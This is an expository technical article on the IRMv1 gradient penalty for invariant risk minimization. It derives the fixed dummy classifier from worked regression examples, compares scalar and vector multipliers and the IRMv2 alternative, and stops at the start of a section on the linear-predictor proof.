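# The IRMv1 gradient penalty with a fixed dummy classifier

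## The learning problem the penalty was made for

In machine learning, IRMv1 is a training objective for models that must keep working when the data change. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* as the practical version of a broader principle, also called invariant risk minimization (IRM), that a model trained on several datasets should rely only on correlations that hold in all of them. IRMv1 adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The model's output is multiplied by a number, the "dummy classifier" of this report's title, which stays at 1.0 throughout training. The penalty depends on how fast the loss in each dataset would change if that number moved slightly away from 1.

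The same paper illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low error by separating green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data, but with a strength that depends on where the pictures come from. Green pasture might appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This difference is the only clue in the data that the background is unreliable, and a learner that pools all the pictures loses it.

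### Environments, risk and ordinary training

IRM keeps data from different environments separate. An environment, indexed by $e$, is a dataset for the same prediction task as the others, but collected under different conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task stays the same but vocabulary, style and local biases differ. Each environment has its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The learner has data from a few training environments, the set $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and must predict well in a much larger set of environments that nobody has sampled.

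Environments have to differ in ways that help show which correlations are stable. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show this. Machine learning practitioners usually remove differences between environments on purpose. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the digits of different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

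The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

For regression, the loss $\ell$ is the squared loss with a factor of one half, $\ell(\hat y, y) = \tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses the same convention. The half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating. In practice the expectation is unknown, so an average over examples replaces it.

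Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the predictor with the smallest total risk,

$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f).$$

When the environments contribute equally many examples, minimizing the total risk over the training environments is the same as pooling the data and minimizing the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues want a small worst-case risk, the maximum of $R^e(f)$ over all the environments that might arise, and a small total over the training environments does not guarantee this.

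### A regression with one stable input and one unstable one

The paper's first example shows how far apart the two can be, and it is simple enough to solve by hand. Write $N(0, s)$ for Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $s$, and generate two inputs and a target in this order, with all the noise terms independent:

$$X_1 = N(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1).$$

Environments differ only in the variance $s$, and the two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ with a linear function of $X_1$, $X_2$, or both. The least-squares coefficients are as follows.

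| Inputs used | Coefficients for any $s$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $s/(s + \tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$, $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Each input is a noisy reading of $Y$, the first with error variance $s$ and the second with error variance 1. The best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance, so the weights in the last row change with $s$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient that does not depend on the environment.

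It is also the regression with the highest training risk. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ gives a risk of $s/2$, which is 5 in the first environment and 10 in the second. Regressing on both inputs within each environment lowers the risk to about 0.45 and 0.48. Minimizing the total risk over the two environments gives the predictor $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, which puts almost all its weight on $X_2$. This predictor does nearly as well in each environment as the regression fitted to that environment alone.

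In an environment with $s = 0.1$, the compromise has a risk of about 0.44, while the rule "predict $X_1$" has a risk of 0.05. If the instrument that produces $X_2$ breaks and reads one million whatever $Y$ is, the compromise is off by more than 900,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ does exactly as well as before. Because $X_2$ can be made arbitrarily large, Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that $X_1$ with coefficient 1 is the only one of these predictors with a finite worst-case risk, as long as the noise in $Y$ stays bounded.

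Reweighting the environments does not bring the coefficient on $X_2$ to zero. Any positive weights on the two training environments give a coefficient of $\bar s/(\bar s + 1)$, where $\bar s$ is the weighted mean of 10 and 20, so it always lies between 0.909 and 0.952. Minimizing the larger of the two risks, with or without first subtracting a baseline for each environment, fails for the same reason, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the risks. To reach zero, a method has to use the fact that the best coefficient on $X_2$ differs between the environments.

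In causal terms, $X_1$ in the example is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The rule that predicts an outcome from its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on the other variables. Earlier methods used this to search for a subset of input variables with a stable relation to the target. Arjovsky points out in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that such a search makes little sense for photographs. A cow can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label, and the stable features have to be learned.

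### The exact IRM problem

To learn them, IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. Writers on IRM call $w$ a classifier even when the task is regression. In a neural network, one can think of $w$ as the last layer and $\Phi$ as everything before it. For the cows and camels, a good $\Phi$ would keep the animal's shape and drop the background colour.

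The predictor $w \circ \Phi$ is an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every environment. The exact IRM problem is to find the best such predictor:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The problem is to find the representation and classifier with the smallest total risk, considering only pairs for which no single environment would have lower risk with a different classifier on the same features. This constraint is the only difference from ordinary training, which minimizes total risk without it.

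If $w$ can be any function, the best classifier under the squared loss, or under the logistic loss common in two-class problems, depends only on the average label among inputs with given features. One classifier can therefore be best in every environment, as the constraint requires, exactly when the average label is the same in any two environments for every feature value they share. Kamath and colleagues prove this. The frequency of feature values may differ between environments, as it does for $X_1$ when its variance doubles, provided that the average label at each value stays the same.

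Four candidate representations for the regression example illustrate the constraint. If $\Phi$ keeps both inputs, the best classifiers are (0.091, 0.909) in one environment and (0.048, 0.952) in the other, so no single $w$ is optimal in both. Keeping only $X_2$ also violates the constraint, because the best coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. Keeping only $X_1$ satisfies it, with $w = 1$ in both environments and a total risk of 15. Discarding both inputs and outputting a constant also satisfies it, because the best constant guess for $Y$ is 0 in both environments, but the total risk is 30.

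The last case shows why the total risk has to remain in the problem. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) makes the same point with a model that guesses at random. Such a model is trivially invariant because it behaves the same way in every environment, but it is useless in all of them.

The example also shows that the method needs training environments in which the shortcut's strength differs. If both training environments had $s = 10$, the representation with both inputs would have satisfied the constraint and been chosen for its much lower risk. A shortcut whose strength is the same in all the training environments counts as a stable feature in this problem.

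### Why the problem is nested

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the problem in the same form seven years after the original paper. He grants that the evidence favoring IRM over ordinary training was limited, and describes the problem as non-convex and computationally hard. Much of the difficulty comes from the "arg min" inside the constraint, which makes the problem bi-level, meaning that the statement of the upper-level problem contains the solution of a lower-level one. Here the upper level chooses the representation, and the lower level fits the best classifier to it in each environment.

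A representation with one adjustable number makes this concrete. Let $\Phi(x) = x_1 + c\,x_2$, and let the classifier be a single number that multiplies it. For a given $c$, the best classifier in the environment with variance $s$ is

$$w_s(c) = \frac{s(1 + 2c)}{s(1 + 2c) + (2s + 1)c^2}.$$

At $c = 1$ this is 0.588 for $s = 10$ and 0.594 for $s = 20$, so $c = 1$ violates the constraint. The two values agree at $c = 0$, where both are 1, and again at $c = -\tfrac12$, where both are 0 and the predictor is a useless constant. Checking each value of $c$ takes two regressions, one for each environment. In this example a formula gives the regression results, but with a deep network for $\Phi$ there is no formula, and every trial setting of its millions of parameters requires a new optimization in every environment.

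Checking is only half of the job, because neural networks learn by gradient descent: at each step one needs to know how the objective responds to a small change in the parameters. Call the parameters of the representation $\theta$, the upper-level objective $F$, and the lower-level solution $w^*(\theta)$. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, write the derivative, by the chain rule, as

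$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the representation. The second arises because the best classifier changes with the representation, and computing it requires differentiating through the solution of an optimization problem. Zhang and colleagues call $dw^*/d\theta$ the implicit gradient. It does not always exist, and guaranteeing that it does requires fairly strong assumptions, such as a strongly convex lower-level loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). When it does exist, the usual way to compute it uses second derivatives of the lower-level loss.

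Unlike the textbook case, IRM has one lower-level problem for each environment, and these problems must share a solution. Yoshida and Slavakis stress that minimizing the combined loss over $w$ would not satisfy this requirement, since $w$ has to minimize each environment's loss. For most representations no such $w$ exists, and a small change to a representation that has one will usually produce a representation that does not.

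### The zero-gradient condition and the IRMv1 objective

The way out rests on one fact from calculus. If a function $h(w)$ is convex and differentiable, then $w_0$ minimizes it exactly when its gradient at $w_0$ is zero. One direction holds for any differentiable function with no restriction on $w$: at a minimum the slope vanishes. The other direction needs convexity, which means that the graph lies on or above each of its tangents,

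$$h(w) \ge h(w_0) + \nabla h(w_0)^\top (w - w_0) \quad \text{for all } w.$$

If $\nabla h(w_0) = 0$, the right-hand side is $h(w_0)$, so no other $w$ gives a lower value. One can therefore test whether a classifier is optimal by computing the gradient at that classifier, without searching for the optimal one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) applies the same equivalence to IRM, where a penalty of zero means that the constraint holds if the inner problem is convex.

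The loss only needs to be convex in $w$ with $\Phi$ held fixed, so the representation $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear. This condition holds if $w$ is linear and the loss is the squared loss or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification). It generally fails if $w$ is a nonlinear network, and Arjovsky warns in his thesis that a zero gradient may then indicate a saddle point rather than a minimum.

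The condition distinguishes the two predictors in the regression example. To check it, we multiply each predictor by a number $w$ and differentiate the risk with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$. For the rule "predict $X_1$", the derivative is $(w - 1)s$, which is zero at $w = 1$ in both environments. For the ordinary-training compromise $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, it is about $+0.29$ at $s = 10$ and $-0.29$ at $s = 20$, so a slightly smaller output would reduce the risk in the first environment and a slightly larger one would reduce it in the second. Ordinary training settles on this compromise because it minimizes the total risk, which only requires the two derivatives to add up to zero. The exact IRM problem requires each derivative to be zero.

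IRMv1 turns that requirement into a penalty. Write $g_e$ for the scalar derivative, the slope of the risk in environment $e$ when a number $w$ multiplies the model's output, taken at $w = 1$:

$$g_e(\Phi) = \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w = 1.0}.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a measure of how badly it fails, fix the classifier at 1.0, and arrive at the objective

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, g_e(\Phi)^2 \Big).$$

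Here $\Phi$ alone makes the prediction. It outputs the predicted value or, in classification, the logit, a real number that the model turns into a probability. The symbol $w$ appears only in $g_e$, as the number 1.0 that multiplies this output. The penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the squared derivative counts relative to the risk, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues note that the dummy classifier is not trainable and that the gradients of the penalty update the parameters of $\Phi$. There is no longer an inner optimization, so standard gradient descent can minimize the single objective that remains.

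## The derivation: replacing the constraint with a gradient penalty

The zero-gradient condition leads to IRMv1 quickly, but it does not explain why the penalty is a squared gradient rather than another measure of constraint violation, or why the classifier should be fixed at 1.0. Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at both choices by starting from more obvious ones and working out where they fail.

They begin by softening the constraint. In the exact IRM problem a pair $(\Phi, w)$ either satisfies the constraint or is inadmissible, and an optimizer learns nothing about how close an inadmissible pair came. The softened problem admits every pair and charges for the violation:

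$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ measures how far $w$ is from minimizing the risk in environment $e$ on the features that $\Phi$ produces. It should be zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in $e$, and it must be differentiable in $\Phi$ and $w$ so that we can use gradient descent. From here on, the classifier is linear, so $w$ is a vector with one coefficient per feature and the prediction is $w^\top \Phi(x)$.

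### The distance to the best classifier

For the squared loss, the best linear classifier in an environment has a formula. Let $G_e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]$ be the Gram matrix, the table of average products between features, and let $b_e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e]$. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is $G_e w - b_e$. Setting it to zero gives the normal equations of least squares, $G_e w = b_e$, and if $G_e$ has an inverse their solution is $w_e = G_e^{-1} b_e$. The obvious penalty is the squared distance to this solution:

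$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}}(w, \Phi, e) = \lVert w - w_e \rVert^2.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues test the penalty on the two-input regression from the previous section. The representation outputs two features, $\Phi_c(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, where $c$ scales the unstable input $X_2$, and the classifier is $w = (1, 0)$. Since the classifier puts no weight on the second feature, the prediction is $X_1$ and the risk is $s/2$ for every $c$, so only the penalty can distinguish these representations. The constraint holds at $c = 0$, where the representation discards $X_2$, but fails at any other $c$ because a classifier fitted to a single environment would use the second feature.

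The least-squares coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$. The second feature is $cX_2$, so its coefficient has to be $s/(c(s+1))$ to have the same effect, and the penalty comes to

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}} = \left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

For $s = 10$ this is 1.65 at $c = 1$ and 83.5 at $c = 0.1$, and it grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. At $c = 0$, the second feature is always zero, so its coefficient is arbitrary, and setting it to zero gives a distance of 0. The distance therefore drops from arbitrarily large values to 0 at the one representation that satisfies the constraint, and gradient descent from any other starting point moves away from it. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$. By this formula it falls only to $(s/(s+1))^2$, which is 0.83 for $s = 10$, but in both cases descent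 leads away from $c = 0$.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* also reports that strong regularization of the regression, which keeps the coefficients from exploding, does not repair the penalty. For example, adding 0.1 to the diagonal of the Gram matrix at $s = 10$ makes the penalty continuous, but it rises from almost zero at $c = 0$ to about 23 near $c = 0.095$, then falls to 1.63 at $c = 1$. Descent from $c = 1$ therefore still moves in the wrong direction, away from $c = 0$.

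The underlying problem is that the distance between coefficients is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ. A coefficient of 9.09 on $0.1X_2$ contributes the same amount to the prediction as a coefficient of 0.909 on $X_2$, but its square is a hundred times larger.

### Undoing the matrix inversion

The infinity comes from the inverse of $G_e$, so the next step removes it. Multiplying the difference $w - w_e$ by the Gram matrix gives $G_e w - b_e$, and the penalty becomes

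$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \lVert G_e w - b_e \rVert^2.$$

This measures how badly $w$ violates the normal equations, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. It does not require $G_e$ to be invertible, and it is smooth because it is a polynomial in $w$ and the features.

In the example, the first entry of $G_e w - b_e$ is $s - s = 0$ and the second is $cs - 2cs = -cs$, so the penalty is $c^2 s^2$. For $s = 10$, the penalty is 100 at $c = 1$, 1 at $c = 0.1$ and 0 at $c = 0$. It now decreases toward the invariant representation at $c = 0$ from both sides.

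When the squared loss includes a factor of one half, $G_e w - b_e$ is the gradient of the risk, and $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is the squared length of that gradient. Starting from the zero-gradient condition therefore leads to the same formula as fixing the distance penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the new penalty is not convex for a general $\Phi$. The Gram matrix contains products of features, so even with a linear $\Phi$ the penalty is a polynomial of degree four in the parameters of $\Phi$, and where descent ends can depend on where it starts. The penalty also depends on the scale of the features. At $s = 20$ it is $400c^2$, four times its value at $s = 10$, although the distance penalty differs by only about 10% between the two environments. While $w$ is free, this dependence on scale is enough to make the method fail.

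### The rescaling loophole

Multiply every feature by a number $\gamma$ and divide $w$ by the same number. The predictions stay the same, and so does the risk. But the gradient is the average product of the features and the prediction error, so it shrinks with the features:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma} w, \gamma\Phi, e\right) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\Phi(X^e)\,(w^\top\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\big] \big\rVert^2 = \gamma^2\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e).$$

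In the regression example, ordinary training finds the compromise $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. If $\Phi$ passes both inputs through unchanged and $w = (\tfrac{1}{16}, \tfrac{15}{16})$, the penalty is $(15 - s)^2/256$, or 0.098 in each training environment. If $\Phi$ instead outputs one hundredth of each input and $w = (6.25, 93.75)$, the predictions are the same but the penalty falls to 0.0000098. So for any finite $\lambda$, a learner that adjusts both $\Phi$ and $w$ can bring the objective arbitrarily close to the minimum of ordinary training while still relying on the shortcut. A neural network could do this by shrinking the weights of its last hidden layer and increasing those of its output layer.

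*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* leaves $w$ free in the gradient penalty and equates the penalized problem with the exact one at $\lambda = \infty$. An infinite weight closes the loophole because $\gamma^2$ times a positive number is positive however small $\gamma$ is, but no one can train with an infinite weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$. This costs nothing in the set of available predictors, because a representation and a classifier together describe a predictor in infinitely many equivalent ways. For any invertible map $\Psi$,

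$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi).$$

For any nonzero vectors $w$ and $\tilde w$, some invertible matrix maps $w$ to $\tilde w$, so we can replace the classifier with any nonzero $\tilde w$ and adjust the representation to keep the predictions the same. For example, the compromise above becomes $\tilde w = (1, 0)$ acting on the features $\tfrac{1}{16}x_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}x_2$ and $x_2$. Every linear classifier on the old features has a counterpart on the new ones that makes the same predictions, so if $w$ was optimal on the old features in some environment, $\tilde w$ is optimal on the new ones in that environment.

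The search can therefore leave out all representations except those whose best classifier is the same prescribed $\tilde w$ in every environment, and optimize over $\Phi$ alone:

$$L_{\tilde w}(\Phi) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(\tilde w, \Phi, e) \Big).$$

According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the solutions tend to those of the exact problem with linear classifiers as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Kamath and colleagues, as well as Yoshida and Slavakis, give the one-dimensional version of the argument, in which multiplying a single feature by a nonzero number $a$ gives the same predictor as applying the classifier 1 to $a$ times the feature. No rescaling turns $a = 0$ into 1, but a representation that always outputs zero gives the same predictor.

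Once $w$ is fixed, shrinking the features shrinks the predictions. If the representation outputs the compromise and the classifier is 1, cutting the output to a tenth raises the risk at $s = 10$ from 0.46 to 8.16 and the penalty from 0.086 to 3.03. Shrinking the output to zero removes the penalty but leaves the useless constant predictor.

### From a fixed vector to the number 1.0

The freedom to choose $\tilde w$ has an odd consequence. The vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ is a valid choice, and with it the first feature alone makes the prediction. The other features appear only in the penalty, which is the sum of the squares of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi_j(\Phi_1 - Y)]$ over all features $j$. A model can set every feature except the first to zero, which deletes their terms from the penalty and does not affect the risk. The first term is all that remains. One may as well start with a representation that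 has a single output and let the classifier be the scalar 1.0, and for linear predictors a theorem in the same paper guarantees that this is enough. The penalty is then

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(1.0, \Phi, e) = \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\big]\big)^2.$$

After this step, the penalty depends on the representation only through the final output. In the example with $\Phi_c(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, the prediction was $X_1$ for every $c$, and its scalar penalty is zero. The vector penalty was $c^2s^2$, all of it from the second feature, which is unstable but which the classifier left unused. Omitting that term causes no problem here, because $X_1$ is the right rule.

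The last step is to notice that $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$ is the derivative of $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(w\Phi - Y)^2]$ at $w = 1$. It is the scalar derivative $g_e$, and the penalty is $g_e^2$, as in IRMv1. Written as a derivative of the risk, the penalty no longer depends on the normal equations and makes sense for other losses. By the chain rule,

$$g_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\; \ell'(\Phi(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

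where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-\Phi Y})$ with labels $-1$ and $+1$, this is $-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y/(1 + e^{\Phi Y})]$. For a convex loss, as before, a zero derivative proves that 1.0 is the best multiplier. Yoshida and Slavakis point out that the objective itself only needs a differentiable risk.

### One multiplier or one for each output

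A model that chooses among $k$ classes usually has $k$ outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all of them by the same scalar, while Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give each output its own multiplier. Their dummy classifier is a vector of $k$ ones, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of the gradient's $k$ entries. They remark that the 2019 derivation concentrated on models with a single output. A full linear classifier from $k$ features to $k$ outputs would have $k^2$ coefficients, so both versions test only some of the ways a linear classifier could improve on the model.

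The two versions are easy to compare. Let $g_{e,j}$ be the derivative of the risk with respect to a multiplier on output $j$ alone. Moving one shared multiplier moves all of them together, so its derivative is the sum of the $g_{e,j}$:

$$\text{one scalar: } \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_{e,j}\Big)^2, \qquad \text{vector of ones: } \sum_{j=1}^{k} g_{e,j}^2.$$

If the vector penalty is zero, the scalar penalty is zero too. The reverse does not hold, because positive and negative entries can cancel.

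Extending the regression example shows how serious the cancellation can be. Suppose a model predicts two targets, each from an independent copy of the two-input regression. In one training environment the copies have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, and in the other they have $s = 20$ and $s = 10$. The best linear predictor under ordinary training is again $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$ for each copy. Within each environment, its derivatives are $+0.29$ for the copy with $s = 10$ and $-0.29$ for the copy with $s = 20$, which cancel exactly. The scalar penalty is therefore zero for a predictor that relies almost entirely on shortcuts, and raising $\lambda$ does not move training away from it. The vector penalty is 0.17 in each environment.

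The vector version has its own weakness in classification, where it can assign different penalties to two models with identical predictions. Models with several classes usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the scalar penalty unchanged, but it generally changes the vector penalty. Both versions are called IRMv1. Grunenwald and colleagues, for instance, use the single scalar in their work on text classification. Results for tasks with many classes may therefore depend on which version the experimenters used.

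### The objection to dropping the inverse

Removing the inverse of the Gram matrix fixed the penalty in the regression example, but it also changed how large the penalty is for representations that violate the constraint. Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues object in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* that the new penalty can be tiny for a representation that is far from invariant.

When some combination of features varies very little, the Gram matrix $G_e$ has a small eigenvalue in that direction, so multiplying by $G_e$ shrinks any classifier error along it. The gradient can therefore be close to zero even when the coefficient is badly wrong. Khezeli and colleagues measure this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For the representation $(x_1, c\,x_2)$, this ratio goes to infinity both as $c$ approaches zero and as $c$ grows.

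The main evidence in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* is a counterexample. Its data have stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ shortcut features. The shortcut features are Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the label and the environment. The representation always keeps the stable features. It discards the shortcut features when they fall inside large balls around the training means and keeps them everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian samples lie at about the same distance from their mean, so balls slightly larger than that distance contain almost all the training data. On those data, the predictor is nearly identical to the best invariant one. In a new environment whose mean is far enough away, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training. If the relation between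 the shortcut features and the label has reversed, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

The gradient penalty hardly registers any of this. Let $p$ bound the probability that a training input falls outside the balls. Khezeli and colleagues give

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min\{\varepsilon - 1, (\varepsilon - 1)^2\}/8\big),$$

where $\varepsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls, and the penalty is at most of order $p^2$. With 100 shortcut features and $\varepsilon = 2$, $p$ is about 0.0000037 and its square is about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. They prove that the condition number of the Gram matrix in this case is at least of order $1/p$.

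Strictly speaking, the diagnosis concerns the version with a vector classifier, because in IRMv1 proper the Gram matrix is a single number, the mean squared output, which can't be ill-conditioned. The counterexample still applies because, for the output $w^\top\Phi$, the scalar derivative is the inner product of $w$ with the full gradient. If the gradient is tiny and $w$ is of ordinary size, the scalar derivative is also tiny.

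As an alternative, Khezeli and colleagues propose to multiply by the square root of the Gram matrix. Their penalty, which they call IRMv2, is

$$\big\lVert G_e^{1/2}(w - w_e) \big\rVert^2 = (w - w_e)^\top G_e\,(w - w_e) = 2\,\big(R^e(w^\top\Phi) - R^e(w_e^\top\Phi)\big).$$

With the squared loss, their penalty is twice the excess risk, which is the amount by which the risk of $w$ exceeds the lowest risk a linear classifier can reach on the same features. (The 2 appears because their penalty omits the factor of one half in the loss.) Unlike a squared gradient, their penalty is in the same units as the risk. They also prove that the gradient penalty lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of $G_e$ times their penalty, so the two can differ greatly only if some eigenvalue is very small or very large.

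For the representation $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ and the classifier $(1, 0)$ at $s = 10$, the three candidates compare as follows.

| Penalty | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, $\lVert w - w_e \rVert^2$ | 0 | 83.5 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| IRMv2, $\lVert G_e^{1/2}(w - w_e) \rVert^2$ | 0 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| Normal equations, $\lVert G_e(w - w_e) \rVert^2$ | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

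The IRMv2 penalty is $s^2/(s+1)$ for every $c$ except zero. This correctly describes the features, since a classifier can use $0.1X_2$ as well as it can use $X_2$. But it makes the penalty less useful to minimize, because a function that is flat except for a drop at $c = 0$ gives gradient descent no direction. The gradient penalty slopes towards zero because it depends on the scale of the features, which is the property Khezeli and colleagues object to.

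Their method refits the classifier at each training step instead of fixing it at $(1, 0)$ or 1.0. It fits a least-squares classifier in every environment, combines these into the classifier with the lowest total risk, computes the penalty for that classifier, and updates the representation. Refitting removes the rescaling loophole because the classifier adjusts to cancel any change of scale in the features. It also cancels every other invertible linear change, so in the regression example the objective has the same value for all linear representations that retain both inputs, and the two penalties always add up to 0.0135. The method can then make progress only if the representation has fewer dimensions than the input. It also requires the squared loss, whereas the gradient penalty works with cross-entropy.

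Khezeli and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case of the counterexample's data model. It assumes that there are more training environments than shortcut features, and that the environments differ enough to satisfy two non-degeneracy conditions. Under these assumptions, if one classifier on a linear representation is optimal in every training environment under the squared loss, then either the classifier is zero or the representation contains no shortcut features. The theorem is about the constraint, and it supports IRMv2 because the IRMv2 penalty is zero only when the constraint holds. The normal-equations penalty with a vector classifier also has this property.

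The new penalty doesn't rule out the nonlinear counterexample either. It could be much larger than the gradient penalty because the Gram matrix is ill-conditioned, but it is still small. Under the squared loss, features that are nonzero on only a fraction $p$ of the inputs can lower the risk by at most order $p$. The excess risk is therefore at most of order $p$, while the gradient penalty is of order $p^2$. With $p$ at four in a million, neither would have much influence on training.

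Both penalties share a further limit that has nothing to do with eigenvalues. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared scalar derivative in every environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast that derivative can change with $w$. For the squared loss this follows in one line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$g_e^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]\;\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]\,R^e(\Phi).$$

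A model that reaches a very low training risk through a shortcut therefore has a very small penalty, provided its outputs are of moderate size. Large neural networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly, so this is a practical concern. The excess risk has an even simpler upper bound, which is the risk itself.

Khezeli and colleagues also suggest keeping the gradient penalty but adapting its weight. In each environment the weight becomes $1/(\lambda_0 + m_e)$, where $m_e$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix and $\lambda_0 \ge 0$ is a constant the user chooses. The weight increases when the features become nearly degenerate, which is when the gradient penalty is most likely to understate a violation.

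Their experiments do not settle which penalty is better. On a small synthetic problem modelled on the cows and camels example, error rates in three environments were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.23 for IRMv2 and 0.47, 0.52 and 0.47 for IRMv1. This result is hard to interpret because two of the IRMv2 figures are lower than those of a reference model trained on data without the shortcut. On another synthetic problem, IRMv1 had an error rate of 0.22 and IRMv2 was close to chance. On four image datasets, with settings chosen on data from the training environments, average accuracy was 77.0% for ordinary training, 76.8% for IRMv2 and 75.4% for IRMv1.

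The clearest difference was on Colored MNIST, a version of the digit data in which colour is the shortcut. In the test environment, where the relation between colour and label is reversed, IRMv1 reached 63.3% accuracy, IRMv2 20.9% and ordinary training 12.4%, with settings chosen on data from that same environment.

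## The proof for linear predictors: why one fixed number is enough

For linear predictors, reducing the classifier to the number 1.0 loses nothing from the exact IRM problem, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove with a few lines of linear algebra. This is surprising because the exact problem requires a whole vector of coefficients to be optimal on a representation with many features, while the scalar derivative only shows whether rescaling the prediction would help.

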